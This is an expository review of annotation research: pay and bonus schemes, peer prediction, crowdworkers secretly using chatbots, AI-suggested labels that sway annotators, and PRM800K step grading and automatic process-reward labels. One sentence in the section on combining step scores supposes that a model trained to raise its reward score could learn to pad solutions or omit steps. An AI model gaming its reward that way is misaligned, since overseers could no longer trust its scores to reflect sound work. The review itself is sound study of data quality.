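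Hourly pay is more common where a company manages the annotators. Kutlu and colleagues report that requesters could hire staff from one such vendor, iMerit, for $6.12 an hour, close to what experienced workers earned in the researchers' own crowd study. A 2010 survey had put average earnings on Mechanical Turk at just under $2 an hour. These figures are too old to indicate present wages, but they show that hourly pay isn't necessarily higher pay. Kutlu and colleagues also cite calls to pay at least the US minimum wage wherever workers live, and worry that paying well above the market rate on open platforms would drive requesters to managed vendors. Workers on those platforms often say they want more work above all. However, the price per item is a poor basis for choosing between platforms and vendors if the cheaper workforce produces rationales that the requester has to discard.

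Expert contracts differ from crowdwork in more than pay. Experts, such as the medical professionals who annotated clinical trials for ERASER, can give reasons that a crowdworker doesn't know and couldn't supply even for more money per item. People on long contracts also have more to lose than the payment for one item. A requester who screens annotators first, as Lightman and colleagues did for PRM800K, depends less on catching bad work later. Comparing crowd and expert rationales is therefore little help in isolating the effect of pay.

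### Bonuses for known answers

Requesters can hide items with known answers among the rest and pay a bonus to workers who get enough of them right. The bonus has to be large enough to cover the extra time careful work takes. On 100 items, spending 40 seconds on each instead of 22 adds half an hour, worth $3.60 to someone who could earn $7.20 an hour elsewhere. If care raises the chance of earning the bonus from 40% to 90%, the bonus must exceed $7.20, on top of $8 in ordinary pay, to make up for that half hour.

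The method also assumes that each test item has one correct answer and that workers can't recognise the tests. When workers give rationales, it can miss a useless reason behind a correct label. The requester could compare a worker's highlights with an expert's, but Sullivan and colleagues found that people who agree on a label often mark different words, so the bonus would penalise some sound reasons. *Boomerang* notes that open-ended tasks can't be scored against known answers at all. The crowdsourcing company Figure Eight asked requesters to write a reason for each known answer, and let workers appeal if they disagreed. This gives some protection to annotators with good but unexpected answers, but creates more work for the requester.

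### A second worker as reviewer

In the third version of the relevance study, one worker rated a page and pasted an excerpt from it, and four others reviewed both. The reviewers said whether they agreed, gave their own rating if they did not, and explained why. In one case, the first worker rated a page "definitely not relevant" to a search for dogs to adopt, but pasted a passage about dogs that needed new homes. The reviewer noticed the contradiction and corrected the rating. Without the excerpt, the reviewer would have had to judge the page from scratch.

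McDonnell and colleagues report that review corrected 82% of the first workers' errors and introduced none. Those figures imply a final accuracy of 96%, which they found when they combined the first worker with all four reviewers. With only one reviewer, accuracy was 85% when they counted a page as not relevant if the two workers disagreed. They also reached 96% at the same cost with five workers and no reviewers, by discarding ratings whose excerpts had little in common with anyone else's. A later study by Kutlu and others found that this kind of filtering reduced accuracy, so it may not work everywhere.

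Reviewers have the same incentives as other workers. They earned $0.05 for a task that took experienced workers 26 seconds, and agreeing would usually be the quickest response. Asking them to explain their decisions made agreeing less tempting, but it also produced more explanations to check. Because the reviewers were correcting ratings, it is unclear whether they would be as good at spotting an excerpt that supports the right rating for a poor reason.

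### Payment by comparison with peers

Peer prediction pays workers according to how their answers compare with those of others who did the same item, so the requester doesn't need a set of known answers. *Incentives for Truthful Reporting in Crowdsourcing* gives three reasons to use it: reviewing work is a burden, both workers and requesters can manipulate a system that pays on approval, and the requester may not know enough about the task to judge the answers.

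The simplest rule pays a worker whose answer matches that of a randomly chosen peer. It can reward dishonesty when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose workers label 80% of reviews positive, and a worker who finds a review negative thinks there is a 40% chance that the peer will agree. Answering "positive" would give the worker a 60% chance of a match, so the honest answer pays less on average.

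*Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* tested a rule called the peer truth serum, which pays more for matching on a rare answer. In its basic form, the reward for a match is proportional to 1/*R*, where *R* is how common the answer is overall. A match on "positive" pays 1/0.8, or 1.25 units, and a match on "negative" pays 1/0.2, or 5. The worker in the example can expect 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75 units for "positive" and 0.4 × 5 = 2 for "negative", so the honest answer now pays more. In the experiments, the rule corrected biases that workers shared, which a majority vote can't do, and increased accuracy by up to 80%.

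Simpler peer-based payments have also done well. *Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared 14 social and financial schemes on a content analysis task. Most made little difference to quality. According to Yin and colleagues, the two that improved it both made pay depend on other workers' responses. Ho and colleagues say one was a penalty for disagreeing with others. They also caution that the bonuses were only $0.03 on a base of $0.30, which may be why rewards for accuracy seemed not to work.

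These rules assume that workers read the item, expect others to answer honestly, and don't coordinate. If every worker marks the first word of every text, a rule that pays for matching answers will pay them all. Paying more for matches on rarer answers helps only if the requester notices how common that answer has become and lowers its reward.

Rationales are harder to compare than labels because two good ones may not match. McDonnell and colleagues measured how much excerpts from the same page overlapped by counting shared characters. They used this measure to filter ratings, not to set pay. They expected workers to choose one of the first plausible passages on the page, and paying for overlap would strengthen that tendency. If workers highlighted words instead, paying for overlap would reward marking "worst" in a hostile film review, which everyone in Sullivan's experiment did, and pay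 little for the indirect evidence that only a few people noticed.

If the requester paid for similar wording, a careless template such as "P implies H" would be one of the safest things to write, and explanations that agree in meaning but share no words could go unrewarded. A language model could compare explanations better by estimating how much one worker's explanation helps to predict another's. The requester would need to subtract whatever the model could already predict from the item and the label, because otherwise workers could earn a reward by restating them. Even then, an annotator with a sound reason that nobody else thought of would earn less than one who gave the expected reason.

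## Annotators who use AI to write or suggest explanations

Language models have made it easier for annotators who are paid per item to earn money without doing the work. This is especially likely with written explanations, because a person takes much longer to write one than to choose a label, while a language model produces one in seconds. Annotators can also paste a written explanation straight into the form, whereas they still have to mark highlights themselves even if a model tells them which words to choose. The requester usually receives only the finished text, which doesn't show who wrote it.

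Older checks offer little protection against AI-written explanations. A model can easily follow e-SNLI's rules about length and highlighted words, and its wording varies enough to pass a template filter or a search for repeated sentences. e-SNLI and CoS-E predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, so AI-written explanations are mainly a problem for newer datasets.

### How many crowdworkers use language models

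Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West made the first estimate in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Around 1 June 2023, they paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers $1 per summary to condense medical abstracts to about 100 words. They expected each summary to take four minutes, which works out to $15 an hour.

General-purpose detectors worked poorly on this task. GPTZero, for example, recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers had made with ChatGPT. The researchers therefore trained their own classifier, mainly on 128 summaries that people had written for a 2019 study and 320 that ChatGPT wrote for the same abstracts. It was 97% accurate on abstracts it had not seen in training.

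The researchers collected 46 distinct summaries. The classifier gave 21 of them (46%) at least a 50% probability of being model-written, and 15 (33%) at least a 98% probability. The published estimate of 33–46% reflects only the choice between these two thresholds. With so few summaries, the margins of error run from 20% to 61%.

Keystroke logs supported the classifier's results. Workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human. Many workers had pasted passages from the abstract, so the researchers also looked at 13 summaries that contained pasted text but little of the abstract's wording. The classifier attributed 10 of them to a model.

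Veselovsky and colleagues chose summarising because it is laborious for people and easy for a model, so their estimate doesn't apply to all crowdwork. A one-sentence e-SNLI explanation may take barely longer to type than to request from a chatbot. Worked solutions and explanations of several sentences are more like the summaries.

### Asking workers not to, and making it harder

A follow-up found similar rates on Prolific in July 2023. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, gave 168 people the same task without mentioning AI, and estimated that about a third used a model. They then randomly assigned 720 others to nine versions of the task. Some workers were asked to use their own words, and others were asked directly not to use language models. Some saw the abstract as an image, so they could not copy the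 text, and others had copying and pasting disabled.

| Estimated use of language models | No hurdle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| "In your own words" | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Combining a direct request with either hurdle cut estimated AI use by a little over 40%. The request for workers' own words had no clear effect by itself. Each version had about 80 participants, so differences of a few points between versions mean little.

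Measures that prevent AI use can also make it harder to detect. The researchers' second, stricter test checked for impossibly fast work and for stray text from ChatGPT's web page. It found no AI use among workers who received the direct request and could not paste, but the paste block also kept them from pasting in any stray text. Asking workers afterwards is no more reliable, since only 11 of the 31 whom the strict test caught admitted using a model.

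Summaries that the classifier attributed to people also kept 6.2% fewer of the abstract's key terms when they were written after a direct request. Veselovsky and colleagues don't establish why. Perhaps some workers who would have used a model wrote hurried summaries instead.

These estimates are more than three years old, and the image hurdle has probably weakened most, because chatbots now read images easily. Newer figures are hard to compare with them. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhang and others in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions. If people still under-report their use, the true figure is higher.

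### What requesters notice and do

Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026, most of them in language processing and related fields. One hundred had collected free text through crowdsourcing, and 44 of those believed they had seen model-written responses. Among researchers with more than five years' experience, the share was 60%. These are shares of researchers, so they don't show how many responses models wrote. People who worry about the problem may also have been more likely to answer the survey. Nine respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

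Of the 44 researchers, 28 had noticed an AI-like writing style and 28 unusually fast work. Only five used automatic detectors. Almost all had expected the problem, but ten of them took no precautions, and five of those ten were unsure what to do. The most common precaution was a warning, which a worker can ignore.

More than half of the 44 excluded suspect responses and a quarter set them aside for separate analysis, but six kept them without special treatment. Seventeen rejected the submissions, which is a severe response to uncertain evidence. In the first Prolific study, the classifier flagged 9% of summaries from workers who had not copied any text. Some of these workers may have retyped a chatbot's answer, but if they were all honest, a requester who relied on the classifier would reject 9% of honest work.

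### Scoring workers without known answers

Multiple-choice answers contain no prose to analyse for signs that a worker copied a model. Ordinary peer prediction, which compares workers' answers with those of their peers, can reward copying because workers who copy the same model agree with one another. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method by having the requester also get answers from a model, then measure how much workers agree beyond what those answers explain.

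Suppose workers label comments as toxic or non-toxic. The requester first splits the comments into two groups according to its own model's labels. Within each group, the method calculates how often each worker and a peer agree on the same comment, then subtracts how often the worker's answer matches the peer's answer to a different comment in that group. It then combines the results from the two groups.

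If two honest workers each find 60% of the first group toxic, they would match on 52% of unrelated comments by chance (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If they agree on 80% of the same comments, each scores 0.28 (0.80 − 0.52). A worker who copies the model answers "toxic" every time. This worker matches an honest peer on 60% of the same comments and 60% of different ones, and so scores zero. Two copiers also score zero, because their answers always match, whether the comments are the same or different.

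In practice, a model can answer the same question differently on another run, so the requester's answers won't exactly match the ones workers copied. How much this matters depends on what workers do. A worker who forms a judgment and then strategically blends it with a model's answer could gain from any overlap among copied answers that the requester's sample doesn't account for. The sample would have to account for nearly all of the overlap to rule this out, and it did not when Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested five models, even when every answer came from the same model.

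A weaker assumption is enough if workers simply answer some questions honestly and copy or guess the rest. After allowing for the requester's sample, honest answers must have more in common with each other than copied answers have with honest answers or with each other. This generally held when the requester and the copiers used the same model. One exception was GPT-4 on a dataset of preferences between chatbot responses, where its answers from separate runs had more in common than people's answers did. The method also assumes that human judgment is the standard. If a model were better at the task than people, the score could reward mistakes that people share.

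To test detection, the researchers replaced some workers' answers with GPT-4's and other workers' with random or lopsided ones. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen worker with original answers scores higher than a randomly chosen one with replaced answers.

| Task | Comparison with peers only | Also using the requester's model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.84 | 0.85 |
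| Offensive comments | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferences between responses | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The requester's model answers made a large difference only for preferences. Some of the original workers may have been careless, which would lower both columns. The simulated copiers used the model on every item, but a real worker might use it only for hard ones.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a version for text, using peer reviews of 500 conference papers. GPT-4 converted each review into 19 scores for its opinions on matters such as novelty and clarity. The method then removed what these scores had in common with the scores of a model-written review, and compared the remainder with other people's reviews. This worked better than comparing the reviews directly, but the researchers treat it as a first step.

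The label version can miss AI-written rationales because an annotator can choose the label honestly and have a model write only the explanation, which leaves the label score unchanged. The text version might catch this, but it could also penalise an annotator whose honest reason happens to match the model's.

### Suggestions from the requester

Some requesters provide the AI themselves and ask annotators to review its suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 410 Prolific workers. In the main part, the workers read 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, and chose from 20 theme labels for each. Some workers received no help. Others saw GPT-4's suggested labels as text, as text identified as AI-generated, or already highlighted in the form. Five people annotated each excerpt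 in each of these versions of the task.

Without help, 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested were applied by a majority of annotators. With suggestions, this share rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on the format. Disclosing that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the increase. The share applied by all five annotators rose from 8% to 38% when the labels were already highlighted. A requester who didn't know about the suggestions might take the higher agreement as a sign of reliable data.

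The suggestions also changed what the annotations seemed to show about the community. Unassisted annotators found four excerpts in which people based vaccine decisions on data. Annotators with text suggestions found 19, which made reliance on data one of the more common motivations.

The suggestions also changed GPT-4's own test score. Its average F1 was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text, though its answers were the same. The experiment can't show that the assisted labels were worse, because there was no independent correct answer and GPT-4 may have pointed out themes that people had missed. But the higher score is still circular, because GPT-4's suggestions influenced the labels it was scored against.

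Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions were more confident but no faster. They averaged 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 without suggestions, although they also had to rate the suggestions. They failed basic comprehension checks about as often as unassisted annotators, so they don't seem to have accepted suggestions just to avoid reading. Plausible labels may have persuaded people who were paying attention.

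### Reasons that change the judgment

Schroeder and colleagues supplied labels without reasons, but Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) supplied reasons in *Arguments that Alter Minds*. They took 100 questions from CommonsenseQA and Social IQa, a similar dataset about social situations, and selected the correct answer and one wrong answer to each. For each answer, GPT-4o wrote one rationale arguing that it was plausible and one arguing that it wasn't. Prolific workers then rated the answers from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) after reading one or both rationales.

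One question asks where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer is a bedroom. The rationale against it was that people in many households share bedrooms. This suggests a case where the answer would be wrong, though it adds no information about the person in the question.

| Change in average rating | Rationale in favour | Rationale against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
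| Social IQa, correct answer | −0.26 | −1.39 | −0.75 |
| Social IQa, wrong answer | +0.47 | −0.49 | +0.05 |
| CommonsenseQA, correct answer | −0.44 | −1.08 | −0.65 |
| CommonsenseQA, wrong answer | +0.45 | −0.45 | −0.17 |

Arguments against an answer lowered its ratings in every row. Arguments in favour made wrong answers seem more plausible but made correct ones seem less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that defending something obvious may make people doubt it.

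Another possible explanation is that the ratings without rationales came from an earlier study, and the new participants may have used the middle of the scale more. That would raise low ratings and lower high ones, as happened with the favourable rationales. It would not explain why arguments against wrong answers lowered their already low ratings, so the evidence that rationales can persuade is stronger than the evidence that favourable ones backfire.

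A pre-filled reason can therefore affect the label as well as the wording of the explanation. e-SNLI's annotators saw a label but had to find their own argument for it, which gave them a chance to notice when there wasn't a good one. An annotator who is given both a label and an argument can approve a fluent argument for a wrong label without looking for an alternative.

### Why better suggestions get less checking

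Checking suggestions takes effort, and checkers find errors less often as the model improves. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that the pay needed to keep people vigilant therefore rises as the AI becomes more reliable. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. An employer might then rationally accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

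Suppose checking a suggested label takes 20 seconds, which is worth 4 cents to someone who could earn $7.20 an hour elsewhere. The requester pays only for correct answers, and checking catches every error. If the model is wrong 20% of the time, checking raises the annotator's chance of being paid by 20 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if the payment per correct answer is at least 20 cents. The payment has to be 80 cents at an error rate of 5% and $4 at 1%. At $4, the requester would pay $400 for 100 items to get one error corrected.

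*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that no payment rule based only on accuracy avoids this problem. If payment is proportional to accuracy, the amount needed grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the model's error rate. More complicated rules might slow this growth, but the payment must still increase without limit as *p* approaches zero. Ordinary test items with known answers don't solve the problem either, because an annotator can pass most of them by accepting the model's suggestion.

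Their solution is to deliberately show wrong suggestions on a random share of items, called sentinel tasks, for which the requester knows the answer. Annotators earn a bonus for correcting these errors. In the example, if one item in ten is a sentinel and the bonus is 40 cents, checking an item earns the annotator an average of 4 cents, whether the model is wrong on 20% of the other items or 1%. The requester pays this average of 4 cents per item, plus the cost of preparing the sentinels.

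This works only if annotators can't recognise the planted errors without checking. Yin, Su and Li suggest reusing real mistakes that the model made and people later corrected. In their experiments, the method cut the budget needed for equally precise estimates by about 70 to 80%, but they assumed that annotators' effort would respond to the bonus as the theory predicts, and real annotators' effort may not. Schroeder's annotators spent no less time when they had suggestions, and a larger bonus may not help if a plausible suggestion persuades someone who is already paying attention.

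Sentinels are also harder to use for explanations than for labels. A requester can pair a wrong label with a model-written argument and see whether the annotator corrects the label. But when the label is right and the reason is poor, someone has to judge the annotator's correction. Requesters also can't plant errors in the output of chatbots that annotators use secretly, so they would need to find questions that those chatbots get wrong.

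### When it matters who wrote the reason

Model-written explanations can be accurate and well written. In the Prolific study, summaries that the classifier attributed to models kept 40.1% of the abstracts' key terms, compared with 31.2% for those it attributed to people. They were also more similar to one another (45.6% compared with 27.1%).

That similarity is a serious problem when the requester wants to know how people reason or why they disagree. LiveNLI records different people's reasons for the same label, and ten annotators who used the same chatbot could supply ten versions of one reason. Their agreement would also no longer be independent confirmation. A requester also cannot use rationales secretly written by one model as a human reference for scoring another, because the second model may score well partly by resembling the first. Schroeder and colleagues found that labels from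 Llama, a model made by Meta, matched GPT-4's with an average F1 of 0.62, but matched those of unassisted people with an average F1 of only 0.44.

Who wrote an explanation matters less when the requester only needs it to be correct and can check it. For example, a requester can check each step of a worked solution to an arithmetic problem, whether a person or a model wrote it. But a requester who wants model-written solutions can get them more cheaply without a crowdworker, and training a model on them may affect it differently from training it on human-written ones.

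An annotator writing in a second language may have a sound reason to use AI for help with wording, and may want only the grammar corrected. About half of the 120 researchers who answered Velutharambath and colleagues' question about acceptable use approved of some assistance, most often editing. Even light editing can change meaning, so Velutharambath and colleagues recommend stating which uses are allowed and asking annotators what tool they used and how. Annotators have more reason to answer honestly if the requester pays them regardless of their answer.

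## Grading reasoning steps and writing rubrics

Requesters can also have a model write the reasoning and pay people to grade it. The best-documented example is PRM800K. To build it, Lightman and colleagues had a model based on GPT-4 write step-by-step solutions to competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, and annotators then labelled the steps good, neutral or bad.

Annotators saw each problem's correct final answer but no worked solution. Lightman and colleagues thought a worked solution might bias annotators towards one method, whereas the answer could help them notice their own misunderstandings. The answer is less intrusive than the one supplied in e-SNLI, because annotators didn't have to defend it, but it could still influence their labels. Annotators who see that a solution ends in the wrong number know it contains a mistake, and may be quicker to fault an awkward step.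 The study had no comparison group that worked without the answer.

### What made a step good

The researchers released the instructions for both phases of the project with the data. In phase 2, which produced most of the labels, a good step had to be correct, fit the steps before it and be something a smart person might reasonably try. Annotators also had to be able to verify it in about 30 seconds. They could use a calculator or look up a theorem with a quick web search. If they needed pencil and paper, they had to mark the step bad even if it was correct, because the model had not explained it well enough.

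A bad label can therefore mean that a step is false, is true but hard to check, leads to an obvious dead end, goes in circles or relies on a missing diagram. All these cases have the value −1 in the data, so nobody can separate them without grading the steps again. The time limit also makes the label depend on what the annotator knows. The instructions allow extra time for people who are rusty in an area such as trigonometry, but one person may immediately recognise a step that another has to work out on paper.

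Annotators could label a step good even if the attempt later failed, as long as the failure was not immediately obvious, because the researchers wanted the model to learn to recover from unsuccessful attempts. Correct steps that added nothing, such as restating the problem, were neutral. In one example from the instructions, the solver looks for the last digit of 2 to the power of 10,000 by listing 2¹, 2², 2³ and so on. The first few powers help to reveal a pattern, but later ones only delay stating it. Annotators could switch from good to neutral anywhere between 2⁶ and 2¹⁰, so two people could label several steps differently while both following the rules.

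Another example is the equation *x*² + *x* = 0, which has two solutions, 0 and −1. The solver first rewrites it as *x*(*x* + 1) = 0, which is a good step. Next, the solver divides by *x*, on the condition that *x* is not 0, to get *x* + 1 = 0. This step is also good, or perhaps neutral, because it contains nothing false but doesn't address the case where *x* is 0. The solver then answers *x* = −1, which is a bad step because the solution never dealt with that case.

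The solver arguably first goes wrong by dividing by *x*. But a later step could still cover the missing case, and one does in a variant about whether the solutions are integers, so there the same two opening steps are part of a completely good solution. A model trained on these labels learns to detect when an omission becomes final, which may be well after the solver went wrong.

### Two phases of labelling

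In phase 1, annotators built each solution together with the model. They graded several candidates for the next step, and the solution continued from a randomly chosen good one, or from a neutral one if none was good. If every candidate was bad, annotators could write a step themselves. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made frustratingly slow progress, or in bad steps that needed constant supervision. This phase supplied about 40,000 labels, 5% of the total.

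In phase 2, the model wrote whole solutions in advance and annotators stopped at the first bad step. The researchers also began using their latest process reward model to choose solutions. In each of ten rounds, they sampled many solutions per problem, showed annotators the highest-scoring ones that ended in a wrong answer, and retrained the reward model on the new labels. These convincing wrong solutions are useful because the reward model must have misjudged at least one step in each.

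One published record covers a problem on finding the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000, which is 40,000. The model's 16-step solution gave the answer as 320,000. The annotator marked the first two steps as neutral and the third, which factorised 200,000 incorrectly, as bad. They then graded four alternatives to the third step and finished after 4 minutes and 38 seconds, without labelling the other 13 steps.

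| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that ended in the correct answer | 85.1% | 13.2% |
| Steps that were correct | 58.6% | 74.1% |

Phase 1 probably had a high share of correct solutions because the task had annotators repeatedly steer the model back to a good path. Phase 2 had a low share because the researchers deliberately chose wrong solutions. Correct ones appeared only when the researchers added some by hand or when their automatic check misjudged a final answer.

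The increase in correct steps has more than one cause. Phase 1 annotators graded several candidates at every step, including the ones they rejected, whereas phase 2 annotators mostly graded the steps leading up to a mistake. The phase 2 solutions were also selected because the reward model had scored them highly. Because the researchers changed the task and the selection together, the figures cannot show how much each contributed.

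The percentages give an idea of how much labelling phase 2 saved. Across both phases, 14.2% of solutions reached the correct answer, so phase 1 must have supplied only about 1.4% of the solutions. It supplied 5% of the labels, which means phase 2 needed just over a quarter as many labels per solution.

Stopping early also leaves little information about whether the model noticed and repaired its first mistake, because annotators did not grade the steps that followed. Lightman and colleagues chose this rule partly to keep the comparison with outcome supervision fair. In outcome supervision, a reward model is trained only on whether the whole solution is right, and labels beyond the first mistake would have given step grading an even larger advantage.

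### Screening annotators

The two phases produced 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. The researchers excluded roughly a quarter of the labels from training because they came from quality checks or from tasks that annotators could not complete. About 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remained.

Before starting phase 2, every annotator graded 30 test questions. The researchers had already decided which steps someone could reasonably mark as wrong, and they admitted only people who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. In each round they mixed in 10 to 20 more test questions. They removed annotators whose performance dropped too far and prepared teaching material on common mistakes.

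These checks show whether annotators apply the researchers' rules, including the rule about pencil and paper, but not whether a correct step that is hard to check should get the same label as a false one. Better training would make annotators apply the rule more consistently, but the label would still reflect how easy a step is to check as well as whether it is correct.

### From step labels to a solution score

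A process reward model trained on PRM800K estimates the probability that each step is good, neutral or bad. To rank whole solutions, the researchers multiplied the scores of the individual steps:

solution score = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Here *p* is the probability that a step is acceptable, which depends on whether neutral steps count as good or bad. Lightman and colleagues describe neutral steps in two ways. In the main text, a neutral step is ambiguous, such as one that is subtly misleading or a poor suggestion, which is a reason to count it as bad. In the appendix, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify but makes no progress, which is a reason to count it as good.

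Suppose the three steps of solution A have probabilities of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.85 of being good, and 0.08, 0.45 and 0.05 of being neutral. If neutral counts as good, A scores 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90, or 0.84. If neutral counts as bad, it scores 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.85, or 0.38. Each of the three steps in solution B has a probability of 0.88 of being good and 0.04 of being neutral, so B scores 0.78 if neutral counts as good and 0.68 if it counts as bad. A therefore ranks above B only if neutral counts as good.

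Multiplying step scores also lowers the scores of long solutions. Ten steps that each score 0.98 give an overall score of 0.82, and twenty give 0.67. Using the lowest step score instead would give 0.98 for both.

The researchers tested all four combinations by having the reward model choose among up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems.

| Share of problems solved | Multiply the step scores | Use the lowest step score |
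|---|---|---|
| Neutral counts as good | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Neutral counts as bad | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The best and worst combinations differ by only four problems. With so many solutions to choose from, several good ones may score near the top under any rule. The choice of rule could matter more if a model were trained to raise its score, since it might learn to add harmless filler or leave steps out.

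### The case for the rules

The phase 2 rules made a very large dataset affordable by limiting the time people spent on each step to 30 seconds and, through early stopping, the number of steps they graded. The time limit also favours reasoning that a person can follow, which matters if people are to inspect a model's work.

On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the solution that the resulting reward model picked out of 100 was correct 72.9% of the time. The figure was 63.8% for an outcome-supervised model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

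That comparison was unequal because the outcome-supervised model learned from roughly ten times as many solutions, which had not been selected for being convincing. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large process reward model replaced the annotators. It labelled the same solutions for several small models, some trained on step labels and others on a single verdict on each whole solution. Step labels worked better at every amount of data, and they also beat verdicts based on checking the final answer.

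In a similar simulation, choosing mostly solutions that were convincing but wrong made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient. Retraining the model that selected the solutions, as the researchers had done between rounds of the real project, was unstable and brought no improvement.

These experiments are good evidence for grading steps and for choosing difficult solutions. They don't test the 30-second rule, since no group of annotators graded the same steps for correctness alone. The rule probably does little harm in competition mathematics, where a solver can usually split a hard step into easier ones. It would be a greater problem in research, where a correct step may take an expert an hour to check however well it is explained.

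Quick checks may also miss errors that sound plausible. In one test problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball to hers. The model counted five ways for the bags to end up with the same contents, one for each colour. There are ten, because Bob has two balls of the colour Alice gave him and can return either. The reward model missed the mistake, and hurried annotators could easily miss it too, though there is no evidence that their labels caused the reward model's failure.

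### Step labels without annotators

Paying people to label reasoning steps is expensive, so researchers often generate the labels automatically. In Monte Carlo estimation, a model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of completions that reach the known answer. Many projects then label the step correct if at least one completion succeeds.

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains that these labels err in both directions because a model may recover from a wrong step or fail after a correct one. Suppose it recovers from a wrong step in 20% of completions. The chance that at least one of eight completions reaches the answer is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, so the step will usually count as correct. On a very hard problem, the model might succeed in only 5% of completions after a correct step. All eight completions would then fail 66% of the time,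 and the step would count as wrong.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic labels from seven models with human labels from PRM800K. The labels matched for 61% to 67% of steps. Discounting completions in which the model had explicitly corrected the step raised agreement to between 67% and 71%. Even this is low, because 73% of steps in PRM800K as a whole are correct. Marking every step correct would therefore match the human labels about as often, although the test subset may have a different balance.

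But some of the mismatches may not be errors. Xie and colleagues treat correctness as an intrinsic property of the reasoning, but PRM800K's annotators also marked steps down for being hard to check. If they marked down a true step because it was terse, and an automatic method labels it correct, the comparison counts that label as a mistake. PRM800K doesn't record why annotators marked a step down, so the share of such cases is unknown.

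Automatic labels can still match human ones for training. Ding and colleagues score each step by dividing the model's success rate after that step by its success rate on the whole problem, with a maximum score of 1. If a model solves a problem 25% of the time and still succeeds 25% of the time after a step, the step scores 1. They also use softer labels just before the first apparent error, where automatic labels are least precise. With 101,000 training examples from a small model, their reward model performed about as well as one trained on PRM800K, and with 197,000 examples from three models it did better. One of the two tests was ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 human-annotated examples, so the comparison still relied partly on human labels.

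### Written reasons for preferring a response

Many requests to chatbots have no single correct answer, so Monte Carlo estimation cannot label the responses. Requesters often have annotators compare two responses instead, and some also ask for a reason. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) gave annotators little guidance on how to write the reason. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) asked for 10 to 50 words in complete sentences, without lists or first-person statements, and barred annotators from using language models. The first sentence had to follow a fixed pattern, such as "@Response 1 is slightly better than @Response 2".

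The HelpSteer3 researchers counted how many of the reasons in each dataset contained keywords related to particular qualities.

| | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in characters | 483 | 215 |
| Correctness | 67.7% | 49.4% |
| Coherence | 66.5% | 49.5% |
| Length of the response | 46.5% | 31.2% |
| Helpfulness | 39.2% | 16.5% |

They attribute the lower figures in HelpSteer3 to the word limit. That is plausible, particularly since the fixed opening takes up 39 to 48 characters, or about a fifth of the average reason. But the datasets also differ in prompts and annotators, and keyword counts are crude. With the same keywords, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had found mentions of correctness in only 12.9% of HelpSteer2's reasons, presumably because they counted differently.

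Specific guidance may also affect which reasons people give. Annotators who compared code had to consider whether it had enough comments and followed an established style. They mentioned length in 38.0% of their reasons and complexity in 12.5%, compared with 31.3% and 8.6% for general requests. Wang, Zeng and colleagues think the guidelines are the likely cause. However, science and mathematics annotators, who had no such guidance, also mentioned both more often than general annotators did (33.5% and 10.7%), so the guidelines probably explain only part of the difference.

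Annotators also differed in how strongly they preferred one response over the other. The general, science and code annotators, managed by the company Scale AI, mostly chose "better" or "much better". The multilingual annotators, managed by another company, Translated, expressed weaker preferences. The researchers suggest that the companies may have trained people differently or that the multilingual prompts were easier. Neither explanation fits all the results, because Scale AI also managed HelpSteer2's annotators, who expressed weaker preferences too, and the code prompts came from the same source as the multilingual ones.

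Training models to write out annotators' reasons did not at first improve their judgments. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained one model to write an annotator's full reason and then a verdict, and another to give only the verdict. The first scored 88.1 on RewardBench, a test of preference judgments, and the second scored 90.0. The researchers suggest that models may be better at working out for themselves why people prefer a response than at learning it from people's explanations. They caution that they had only about 6,600 comparisons, that the reasons were free-form, and that more structured guidance might change the result.

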